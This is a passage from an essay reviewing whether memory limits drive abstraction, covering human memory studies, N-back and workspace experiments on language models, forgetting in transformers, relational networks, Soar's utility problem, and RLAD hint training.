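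*Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* found something similar with reasoning problems. The study used matrix puzzles redesigned to need very little memory and to be easy once split into parts. People with low intelligence scores still did badly on them, but improved greatly when the layout split the puzzles for them. Their difficulty was finding the parts, which more room in memory would not have solved.

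### The man who remembered everything

The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow journalist with an extraordinary memory, for about thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could repeat lists of seventy words or numbers, sometimes even when asked without warning more than fifteen years later. Words evoked vivid images, colours and tastes for him, and he often remembered a list by imagining the items along a familiar street.

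Shereshevsky seems to have been poor at some kinds of abstraction. Luria describes him memorizing a table of numbers as separate images without noticing that the rows followed an obvious pattern (1234, 2345, 3456 and so on). He had trouble with poetry and abstract words because each word brought up its own picture, and he found faces hard to recognize because their expressions kept changing.

This is what one would expect if people form abstractions because they forget. But he was one man, and his vivid images could have caused both his memory and his trouble with abstract ideas. He also relied on long-term memory, like the runner who learned to recall 79 digits, so he may have had no more working memory than anyone else. He held down jobs, raised a family and talked to Luria about his own mind, which shows that someone can remember an enormous amount of detail and still have ordinary concepts.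 At most, his case suggests that good storage can reduce the need to look for patterns.

### What the correlations leave open

When people with larger working memories are better at abstraction, memory may be the cause, but attention or effort may also improve performance on both kinds of test. Good concepts can also raise memory scores by helping people chunk the material. People with different capacities also soon differ in experience, because those who learn faster get more out of every lesson.

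Researchers have tried to increase people's working memory capacity through training and measured the effects. In 2008 a study reported that people who practised a demanding memory task for up to 19 days improved on an intelligence test, but later studies with better controls did not find this. In a review of 87 training studies described by Hagemann and colleagues, people improved a lot on tasks like the ones they had practised (0.8 standard deviations), somewhat on other memory tests (0.3), and hardly at all on reasoning, reading or arithmetic (less than 0.1). The results in mice are more encouraging. Training on two easily confused mazes made them better learners in general, although it mostly improved their attention.

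Working memory capacity is easier to reduce than to increase. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve Raven's puzzles while doing one of four other tasks. Scores fell when the other task occupied the controlling part of working memory. This effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores, compared with 40 per cent in memory tests. Reducing people's available working memory therefore makes them worse at finding abstract rules, at least during a laboratory session, but much of the difference between people has other sources.

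This is good evidence that people need working memory to reason with abstractions. It doesn't settle whether limited working memory gave them a reason to form abstractions, because distracted adults have already formed many concepts, and distraction also reduces their attention. Testing that would require people who had grown up with a working memory of two items, or of twenty, but had otherwise lived the same lives.

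## The memory limits of language models, and what narrowing a machine's memory does

Researchers can change an artificial network's memory, train it again on the same material from the same starting point, and see whether it forms more general concepts. They can't run as closely controlled an experiment on people, because they can't give two groups different working memories and otherwise identical lives. To interpret the result from a network, we need to know what memory limits it had before the change.

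### Storing text and using it

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates over many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. It gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those tokens contain. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

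The earlier text doesn't fade, so a transformer can only go wrong in finding the right token or in using what it finds. Finding it gets harder as the text gets longer, because the tokens compete for weight. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, works out how far a token has to stand out. If its score is Δ higher than the scores of K others, its weight is

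1/(1 + K × e^(−Δ)).

A lead of 5 gives the token 87 per cent of the weight in a text of 24 tokens, but less than 0.02 per cent in a text of a million. To get 99 per cent, the token would need a lead of 7.7 in the short text and 18.4 in the long one. The required lead is less than two and a half times as big in the long text, even though that text is over 40,000 times as long.

A language model with a window of a million tokens has access to all of them, but it can't hold a million items in working memory. An attention head that splits its weight between two tokens passes on a mixture of them. Several heads can fetch several items, but everything they fetch goes into the same list of numbers, and later layers have to tell the items apart. Similarly, a person with an encyclopedia open on the desk has access to millions of words but can't compare a hundred facts at once.

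### Early tests of language and vision models

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task. People see letters one at a time and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the series k, t, r, t, the last letter is a match if N is two. People get much worse as N rises. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2024), Gong, Wan and Wang found that ChatGPT also got worse as N rose, although all the letters were still in its context window. They called its limit strikingly similar to the human one.

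That version of ChatGPT is no longer available, and its scores are only of historical interest. Some of the decline in weaker models may also have come from misunderstanding the task. Hu and Lewis (2025) found that such models can drift into doing an easier task.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Campbell and colleagues studied models that can read pictures as well as text. The models could describe complicated photographs but made mistakes when they had to count a few simple shapes or find an object defined by a combination of features. They did worse when objects shared colours or shapes, which made it easy to attach a feature to the wrong object. People make similar mistakes when they see a display too briefly to examine each object in turn. All the models in the study have since been replaced, so its scores are no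 guide to current systems. The pattern of errors is still interesting because it is what Frankland and colleagues would expect from a system that builds its representations from reusable parts.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how old information interferes with recall of new information. It gave models a series of updates to the same facts and asked only for the latest values, which should have been easy to find because they came just before the question. Each doubling of the amount of interference lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The decline occurred in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and did not depend on the length of their context windows.

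Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 language models and found that older information interfered with newer information more than newer did with older. People usually show the opposite pattern.

In another 2025 study, *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang and colleagues pointed out that the letters in an N-back task stay in the text, so a model never has to keep anything in mind. They instead told models to think of a number without revealing it, then asked whether it was one, two, three and so on. Models often said no to every number. Later work suggests that the title is too strong, because a newer model can hold unspoken content while it does something else.

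### Finding the right letter and misreading it

The decline in N-back scores also appears in models newer than the original ChatGPT, and researchers now have a better idea of its cause. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that a two-layer transformer can learn to do working memory tasks perfectly, while general language models, which are far larger, still struggle. Models with more working memory capacity also tend to do better on standard tests of ability, much as people do. The models' representations of different items overlap, and recalling one item depends on suppressing the others.

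Gong tested this explanation against a rival. On the rival account, neighbouring letters get similar attention scores, so a model often reads the wrong one. Gong gave the N-back task to 15 openly available models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters, including four lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. The measure of performance was

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

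where H is the share of real matches that the model reports and F is the share of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that guesses scores zero, and one that reports 81 per cent of matches and 23 per cent of non-matches scores 1.6.

The median score fell from 2.57 when N was one to 0.91 when N was four and 0.52 when it was six. Larger models did better mainly on the easy versions. The largest model scored 4.28 when N was one, but only 1.15 when N was six. When N was two, models typically accepted as matches 79 per cent of the lures next to the right position, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches.

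When a model missed a real match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right letter. In the median model, they had attended elsewhere in 16 per cent of misses when N was two and 7 per cent when N was three. But in the largest model the figures were 68 and 51 per cent, so misdirected attention may matter more in bigger models.

With lures, the heads nearly always attended to the lure, as one would expect if they search for copies of the current letter. To reject the lure, the model also has to use the letter's position. When N was two, the typical model, given a randomly chosen match and a randomly chosen lure, rated the true match as the more likely match only 63 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity got nearly every pair right, so the position information was present.

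Gong then changed the models' activity directly. Sharpening attention in the most important heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified each irrelevant letter raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 tests. False alarms typically fell from 23 to 9 per cent while hits hardly changed, which takes d′ from 1.6 to 2.3. With N at three, the largest model's score rose from 1.60 to 3.38, better than its unaided score of 2.42 with N at two. Removing this information is only a way to find the cause, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the right one.

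The limit is not built into transformers. Gong trained small two-layer transformers only on the N-back task, and they scored between 6.4 and 7.2 for every N from one to six. The first layer can copy the letter from N places back into the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters directly. A single-layer network can't do this because it has only a weighted average of letters, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are equal. In 2024, Gong and Zhang attributed the decline to attention spreading over too many letters, but they had studied a single-layer network. Their explanation does not apply to most of the language models in the new tests.

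These results fit the theory that general codes cause the memory limit. A language model's representations of letters have to serve many purposes, while the small transformer only does N-back. But the small transformer also had far more practice at the task, so the comparison can't show that generality causes the limit. All 15 language models are small by current standards, and they had to answer without writing anything down. A model that can reason in writing could note the letter N places back before answering, which should make the task much easier.

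### A small workspace inside a large model

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can access. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude, a family of language models made by their employer, Anthropic.

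They began by asking what a model is in a position to say. If h is the activity in one layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final layer)/∂h(this layer)

over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each text. This tells them how a small change in the layer would, on average, change the model's words now or later. It links each word in the vocabulary with a pattern of activity. They call the activity that a few of these patterns can account for the J-space.

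For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

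The J-space is small by every measure in the study:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Word patterns clearly active at one time | About 25 |
| Share of the variation in a layer's activity | At most 10 per cent |
| Words present from a list of unrelated words, counting all workspace layers | About 6 |
| The same, in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Words present from an 80-word list in one category, counting all workspace layers | Nearly all |

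Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model in the last row was representing a category, using the words for its members, so the row doesn't mean that the model was holding 80 separate items. After it had read eight animals, patterns for many other animals were active too, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. When the list switched to colours, the animal patterns disappeared within a few words.

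This looks like a high-level concept replacing separate items that would not fit in a small workspace, but it could also result from how the lens works. The lens finds words the model might output. The next word on a list of animals is likely to be another animal, while a random list gives the model little reason to repeat an earlier word. Nobody asked the model to remember the lists, and they stayed in its context window, so six is not a memory span like those psychologists measure in people.

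Evidence from removing the J-space is stronger. The researchers deleted the ten most active patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It had much less trouble with mathematics problems when it could write out the steps. Writing them out seems to reduce how much the model has to hold in its workspace, much as using paper reduces how much a person has to remember.

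The model could also use the workspace for a silent task. It was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared as it wrote. Huang and colleagues' title therefore now seems too strong, although holding a result while writing one sentence is easier than keeping the same secret number through a series of questions. The model could think about two concepts at once, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active.

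The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the real workspace may be larger. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it invited a commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for their work on workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the study was still changing as they wrote, partly because of their questions.

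If the finding holds up, a model with access to all of its text can still do much of its flexible reasoning through a narrow channel that nobody designed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because many later steps can use intermediate results written in one common format, so the model doesn't need a separate route for every combination. This explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of storage. The format consists of human words partly because the model learned to produce them, so we can't infer from it which concepts a machine would form by itself.

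### Networks that start with a small memory

The memory limit in language models arose from training. To test whether a limit leads to abstraction, researchers have to impose one and see what the network learns.

In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), Jeff Elman narrowed the memory of a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries everything it remembers in a fixed set of units. The size of this store matters. In Gong's N-back tests, one type of recurrent network was nearly perfect for every N with a store of 512 numbers, but with a store of 32 its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8.

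Elman's network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, even when another clause came between them, as in "boys who the dog chases run". The network failed when he trained it on the whole language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the whole language when he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, then lengthened the interval between wipes in stages.

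Elman argued that a short memory hides the long sentences that would mislead a beginner. The network learns simple agreement from short stretches of words and later extends it across clauses. His result became one of the main pieces of evidence for Newport's hypothesis that a small memory helps children learn grammar.

In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) trained similar networks but could not reproduce the benefit of starting small, and found it unnecessary. It became a handicap when they made the language more like English by adding rules about meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs. A network that has access to only three or four words at a time misses the connections in meaning between clauses. They also argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without being forced to.

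Even if Elman was right, his network needed its full memory in the end. A temporary limit may help a learner find simple patterns first, but it doesn't follow that a permanently small memory leads to more general patterns.

### Transformers that forget

Researchers can use transformers to test the idea again with real language. A transformer can normally access everything in its context window, so researchers can add forgetting without changing anything else.

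Mita and colleagues (2025) followed Elman's approach in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*. Early in training, they made it hard for a transformer to use distant words, then gradually removed this limit. The model did better on grammar tests than models with no limit or a constant one. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, point out that the improvement came mostly late in training, after much of the limit had been removed. The early limit could have prepared the model to learn from longer stretches of text, or access to those longer stretches could have been enough to help on its own.

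Thamma and Heilbron used a constant limit. They trained small transformers, with about 14 million parameters, on 10 million words of text and transcribed speech. This is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. They reduced the weight on a word d places back to a fraction B of its normal value:

B = 1 if d is less than E, and otherwise B = 1 − [(d − E + 1)/(n − E)]^(1/(eα)).

Here n is the length of the window, α sets how fast memory fades and e is about 2.72. E is the size of a buffer in which nothing fades, like the brief echo of a sound just heard. With a window of 100 words, a buffer of five and an α of 2, the current word and the four before it keep their full weight. The word five places back keeps 57 per cent, the one ten places back 40 per cent, and the one fifty places back 12 per cent.

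Forgetting improved the models' text predictions and grammar when they had a buffer of three to seven words. Without a buffer, it made their predictions slightly worse, and the faster they forgot, the worse they did. Thamma and Heilbron compared models in pairs that had the same starting values and saw the same text in the same order. The advantage of forgetting with a buffer was consistent across training runs, and it also appeared with 100 million words, about as much as a child hears by age 12.

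This is the best evidence that a permanent memory limit can help a machine learn language, but it is less clear that the limit works by encouraging abstraction. Thamma and Heilbron mention two ways the limit might help. Forgetting exact words may force the learner to find more compact descriptions, or the limit may simply direct it to nearby words, which are usually the most relevant. The buffer results seem to fit the second explanation better. Forgetting that starts immediately puts more pressure on the learner to compress, yet it did harm.

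The grammar test doesn't settle this either. It measures whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model could improve at this by learning a more general rule or by learning more about particular words. Testing the models on invented nouns and verbs would help distinguish the two.

The models with fleeting memory were also worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, although better language models of this size usually predict reading times better. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) found that predictions improved with another kind of forgetting, in which attention heads forget at different rates. Forgetting can therefore help a machine learn without making it read more like a person, and the effect depends on how the machine forgets.

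### Cutting the memory of a trained model

Researchers can also reduce a model's memory after training to test whether the shortage makes it adopt a strategy that needs less memory. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this with a potion-brewing game. On each trial, the player chose one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order. The only feedback was whether the recipe was right.

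With four ingredients to choose from, there are 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion. Someone who tries them at random has to remember every failure, but working through them in a fixed order requires remembering only the order and the last attempt. Many of the 175 people in the study did this, making an average of 13 systematic tests each. The five language models had averages between 0.5 and 3.6.

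The models had access to the whole history of the game, so they may not have needed a system. To test this, the researchers limited them to 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the 188 trials. The models did not become more systematic, and if anything became less so. Most also became less accurate, so the lost trials had been useful.

This counts against the idea that any capable system will respond to a small memory by organizing its work better. It is weaker evidence about where concepts come from, because the models had finished training before the researchers cut their memory, and nothing in the game trained them to work with less. People have had a lifetime to learn to work within the limits of their memory. Molinaro and colleagues also accept that trimming the history is a crude imitation of human memory.

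### Limiting the kind of information

These experiments all limit how much a network can remember or how far back it can reach. Some designs instead limit what kind of information can pass between parts of a network.

Webb and colleagues (2024) describe several in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. In these networks, one part looks at the items and another part learns the rule, but the second part receives only the relations between the items. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the codes for two pictures, it might receive only their similarity,

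rᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ,

which is high if the pictures match and low if they don't. For an apple, a pear and another apple, it learns that the first and third items are alike and the second is different. It would receive much the same numbers for a square, a star and a square, so a rule learned from fruit applies immediately to shapes.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen built a network on this principle in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (2021). It learned rules such as "same" and "different" from a small number of symbols and applied them almost perfectly to new symbols, while several standard networks did much worse. The network's external memory was not small, since it could store a full description of every item, but the part that learned the rule never received those descriptions.

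Restricting the kind of information often reduces the amount as well. If four pictures each have a code of 100 numbers, the second part of the network receives six similarities instead of 400 numbers. But when there are many items with short codes, the restriction can increase the amount. With 200 items and codes of ten numbers each, the second part receives 19,900 similarities instead of 2,000 code numbers, though the similarities still don't specify whether a particular item was red or round.

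Yoshua Bengio proposed a limit on quantity in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), also inspired by the idea of a global workspace. Attention picks out a few elements from a much larger set, and only those few guide the next step of thought. He argued that this should help a network find high-level concepts, because a few good concepts can be enough to make a reliable statement. "If you drop a glass, it will break" involves two or three concepts and is usually true, while hardly any statement about three points in a photograph of the glass would be as reliable and useful.

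In mathematical terms, Bengio assumes that the probability of a situation S is proportional to a product,

f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × f₃(S₃) × …,

in which each factor involves only a few concepts. If there are 20 concepts that can each be true or false, a full table of their combinations has 1,048,576 entries. Thirty factors with three concepts each need only 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. The saving is available only if the world really has variables that combine in this way, so the argument needs the structure of the world as well as the limit. It is the clearest reason so far to think that a limit on the number of items could lead to better concepts and not just fewer, but Bengio offered it as a proposal, without experiments.

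Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested a related design in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. The modules in their networks competed to write to a small shared memory, which all of them could then read. They reported that the limited capacity encouraged the modules to specialize and to combine their work. This supports limiting how much the memory can hold, although the design also changed how information travelled between modules. Sending all messages through one shared memory requires learning far fewer connections than letting every module exchange messages with every other.

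The evidence so far favours limiting the kind of information a model can use, rather than the amount, as a way to produce abstraction. Relational networks, which limit the kind, passed a direct test of abstraction by applying a rule to items they had never seen. Results for limiting the amount are mixed. Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the benefit Elman reported, forgetting helped transformers only when it spared the latest words, and trained models with shorter histories did not become more systematic.

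The drawback of a relational network is that its designers have to know in advance what it should ignore. They test it on problems in which only the relations matter. A network that receives only similarities could learn that two berries are the same colour, but not that red ones are poisonous. The designers do part of the abstraction themselves by deciding which details to withhold, whereas someone learning the concept of a mortgage has to find out which details matter.

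A fairer comparison would give two networks channels that carry the same number of bits, with one channel restricted to relations between items and the other free to carry anything. If the network with the unrestricted channel also learned rules that worked for new items, limiting the amount of information would be enough to produce such rules. If it instead used its few bits to record which familiar items it had seen, the limit would have produced a code for particular cases, much like a chunk.

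## Whether machines do better with abstractions or without them

Researchers can test indirectly whether a machine needs high-level concepts by limiting its memory. They can also give a machine abstractions, or train it to make its own, and compare it with a similar machine that has none. Two essays from 2019 seem to predict opposite results.

### Two essays that seem to disagree

*On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) begins with the example of chess. AlphaZero learned to play without human games, but its programmers had already given it the legal moves and a description of the board as 64 squares, each either empty or holding one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. A robot with a camera has no such description. It receives images that change with the angle, the lighting and the style of the pieces, and it can act only by turning the motors in its joints.

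A chess position takes far fewer bits to describe square by square than as an image. Each square can be in 13 states, so the whole board takes about 64 × log₂ 13 = 237 bits, leaving aside whose turn it is and a few special rules. A small uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 7.4 million bits, and almost none of them matter to the next move.

Konidaris argues that a general-purpose machine can feasibly learn chess only by building a description like AlphaZero's for itself. The machine's designers can't supply the right one in advance, because the same machine may next have to schedule a flight or juggle, and each task needs its own description. The argument depends on computing power being limited, since a machine with unlimited power could in principle plan a whole game as a sequence of motor movements.

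Some neural networks have learned to play Atari video games from raw pixels, apparently without abstractions. Konidaris replies that they probably do build an abstraction, because they pass each image through many layers and choose an action using only the last one. He may well be right, but if every successful network counts as having abstractions, no network's success could disprove his view. A fairer test would be to check whether a network's last layers respond in the same way to the same position under different lighting.

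Sutton (2019) takes the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that over 70 years of AI research, methods that rely on growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game and defeated the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off in the long run. He concludes that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about concepts such as space, objects and symmetry.

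The essays conflict less than they seem to. Sutton objects to abstractions that people supply, but he says that machines should be able to "discover like we can", and Konidaris wants machines to form their own abstractions. A robot that worked out from its camera images what a chess piece is would satisfy both.

Konidaris and Sutton still disagree about how much help a machine needs. Konidaris thinks researchers should work directly on how machines form abstractions, while Sutton trusts general search and learning. It is also hard to distinguish a general method from a built-in idea. Sutton accepts image networks that use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a picture and so builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Relational networks have much more built in, because their designers decide that only the relations between items matter.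 If Sutton is right, larger networks without that restriction should eventually outperform them.

Sutton chose his examples with hindsight, and none of them compares a machine that learns abstractions with an otherwise identical machine that doesn't. To make that comparison, we have to look at particular systems.

### When learning slows a program down

Soar is a program whose designers hoped it would become generally intelligent. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, explain how Soar learns. It stores its knowledge as if-then rules, which it compares with a list of facts about the current situation. If the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then traces which facts the answer depended on and adds a rule that leads straight from those facts to the answer.

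Suppose Soar has six facts, A to F, and the result J depends only on the last four. The new rule is then "if C, D, E and F, then J", with variables in place of particular objects. Soar's designers call such a rule a chunk, but it is closer to an abstraction, because it leaves out A and B and applies to similar new situations.

Tambe and colleagues measured what these rules did to Soar's speed on eight small problems:

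| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in steps | Increase in time per step | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 10.3 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5-fold | 6.7-fold | 0.99 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 17-fold | 0.85 |
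| Two queens | 3 | 5.2-fold | 17-fold | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 0.25 |

The rules greatly reduced the number of steps in every task. But in the last four tasks, each step took so much longer that Soar was no faster overall, or was slower. Five new rules made it four times slower at magic squares.

Soar spent the extra time checking whether the rules it had learned applied. Suppose a rule applies whenever a path of six connections links two points on a map, and every point has four connections. To check the rule, Soar may have to try 4⁶ = 4,096 paths. When it solved the original problem, it could use its knowledge of the map to avoid hopeless directions. But it checks rules by a fixed procedure that its knowledge cannot guide, so it may search those directions too.

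Tambe and colleagues prevented slow rules by restricting the language programmers used to write facts and rules. This guaranteed that every new rule would be quick to check, but it made some tasks harder to describe. Of the several dozen tasks researchers had tried on Soar, only the four at the bottom of the table produced slow rules.

Researchers called the wider difficulty the utility problem. The general condition for avoiding it comes from Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*: the total benefit of using a piece of knowledge has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Let t be the time each test takes, p the share of tests in which the rule applies, s the time it saves when it does, and L the time spent learning it. After n tests, the rule has paid for itself if

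n(ps − t) > L.

Suppose testing whether a rule applies shows that it does one time in ten, and the rule saves 50 milliseconds each time it applies. If a test takes 2 milliseconds, the rule saves a net 3 milliseconds per test on average, so a rule that took 300 milliseconds to learn makes up the learning time after 100 tests. If a test takes 6 milliseconds, the rule loses 1 millisecond per test on average and never makes up the learning time. Even with 6-millisecond tests, a rule that applied half the time would be well worth keeping.

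This condition doesn't involve storage. A program with unlimited memory would still have to choose which abstractions to keep, because checking them takes computation. The history of Soar therefore supports the view that limited computation, more than limited memory, determines which abstractions are worth having.

### Libraries of reusable code

Language models mostly avoid the utility problem for what they learned in training. A typical model does about the same amount of computation for each token however many concepts it has learned, because it doesn't test them one by one. The problem returns when a model keeps abstractions outside its network, for example in a library of functions it must read before using.

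Such libraries would be useful to language models. Aenugu notes that the programs these models write often contain several pieces of code that do the same job, and that researchers have proposed ways to rewrite the programs so that they share code.

The library's value depends on how often later programs use it. Suppose it contains 200 functions with 50-token descriptions, so the model reads 10,000 tokens before writing a program. If the average program uses two of the functions, and each saves the model from writing 300 tokens, the model writes 600 fewer tokens. The library is then worth having only if writing a token costs at least about 17 times as much as reading one. If a quick search first selects the ten functions most likely to be useful, the model reads only 500 tokens, and the library is worth having even if reading and writing cost the same.

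To test whether a machine has learned useful abstractions, researchers can count how many of its library functions later programs call, and check that those programs get worse without them. The size of the library is not evidence. An increase in correct programs is not enough either, because a model that builds a library also gets extra practice and extra attempts, which could explain the increase.

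### Skills and subgoals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *The Value of Abstraction* (2019) draws on this field to argue that any agent with limited space, time and data can benefit from abstract representations. But research on skills shows that the benefit isn't automatic.

A skill in this field has three parts: the situations in which the program can start it, the actions to take, and the condition for stopping. The stopping condition is a subgoal. One popular way to find subgoals, Konidaris writes, is to look for places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. In a building with several rooms, these are the doorways. People seem to choose subgoals on a map in much the same way.

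Badly chosen skills can slow learning down. If a program with four basic actions acquires six useless skills, it has ten choices at each step, and the number of possible sequences of three choices rises from 64 to 1,000. Finding good skills also takes effort, and a program with only one task to learn is unlikely to save as much effort as it used. A program with many related tasks can reuse its skills, provided it can predict which ones it will need. Even a very simple version of the problem of choosing the best skills is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

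Konidaris and colleagues gave a robot a set of skills and had it work out which facts about the world those skills depend on. For example, the robot can open a cupboard only if the door is closed and the robot is standing in front of it with its arms tucked in. The robot used its camera and joint readings to learn symbols for these conditions and for the open door that results. It can ignore the cupboard's colour because none of its skills depend on colour. The method provably keeps exactly what the robot needs to calculate whether a sequence of its skills will work. If designers instead start from a summary of the world, the summary may contain states that no available skill can reach.

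This shows that a machine that already has skills can build useful abstractions from raw sensations, but not that it learns better with them than without. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined that question in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using tasks that involved walking, finding a route and handling objects. They were puzzled that hierarchy helped at all when the program can already see everything relevant to its next action. The program then has nothing to remember, so saving memory can't explain the benefit.

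One study found that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration. Simpler methods that explored in a similar way without a hierarchy did about as well.

Subgoals can help exploration because a program pursuing one tends to keep moving in the same direction. A program that steps left or right at random will typically be about √100 = 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. If it instead picks a random direction and keeps to it for ten steps at a time, it will typically be about 10 × √10 ≈ 32 steps away. However, simply repeating each action ten times has the same effect and requires no concept of where the program is going.

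The study is old by the standards of AI, and it didn't cover language or mathematics. It still shows why a comparison needs a good baseline, since a machine with subgoals can outperform one without them for reasons that have little to do with the subgoals.

### Training a model to write its own hints

A language model working on a mathematics problem also has to explore, but it often sticks with a bad approach instead of trying another. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to suggest abstractions for a problem and another to solve the problem using them. The abstractions were short pieces of advice in English, such as a technique, a useful fact or a warning about a common mistake.

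One problem was to find the probability that a randomly chosen set of divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The model suggested describing each divisor by its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, with a between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 2. For the least common multiple to be 2025, the set must include at least one divisor with a = 4 and at least one with b = 2.

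The 15 divisors form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets. Of these, 2¹² have no divisor with a = 4, 2¹⁰ have none with b = 2, and 2⁸ have neither. This leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 suitable sets, a probability of 109/128. The suggestion didn't contain this answer, and it would work just as well for other numbers.

Qu and colleagues rewarded the first model according to how often the second solved the problem using its advice. To stop the second model from ignoring the advice, they also gave it problems without advice, for which it could earn no reward. The models were small (1.7 billion parameters). Before this training, the first one learned from abstractions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

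The comparison was with DAPO, an established way of training models to reason, which Qu and colleagues applied to the same starting model and the same problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four abstractions where the model received them:

| Test | DAPO, no abstraction | DAPO, with abstraction | RLAD, no abstraction | RLAD, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
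| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR (hard) | 21.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

On all three tests, abstractions slightly helped the model that had trained with them. The gain was largest on the AIME, a contest for American high-school students, where the model scored 4.5 percentage points higher than DAPO without abstractions. The contest has at most 30 problems a year, so this is little more than one extra problem. The paper claims an average improvement of 44 per cent over DAPO on this contest, but its own results show 12 per cent, or 27 per cent if one counts only the best of the four abstractions. In practice, nobody could pick out the best one without knowing the answer.

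Abstractions could also lower scores. On the AMC, the easiest test, the original untrained model's score fell from 86.4 to 78.0 per cent when it was given abstractions. In earlier experiments with untrained models, most combinations of adviser and solver gained nothing. Only long, detailed abstractions from a strong model helped consistently, and the solver had to be capable enough to follow them. As with Soar's rules, using an abstraction takes extra work, which may not be worthwhile when the problem is easy.

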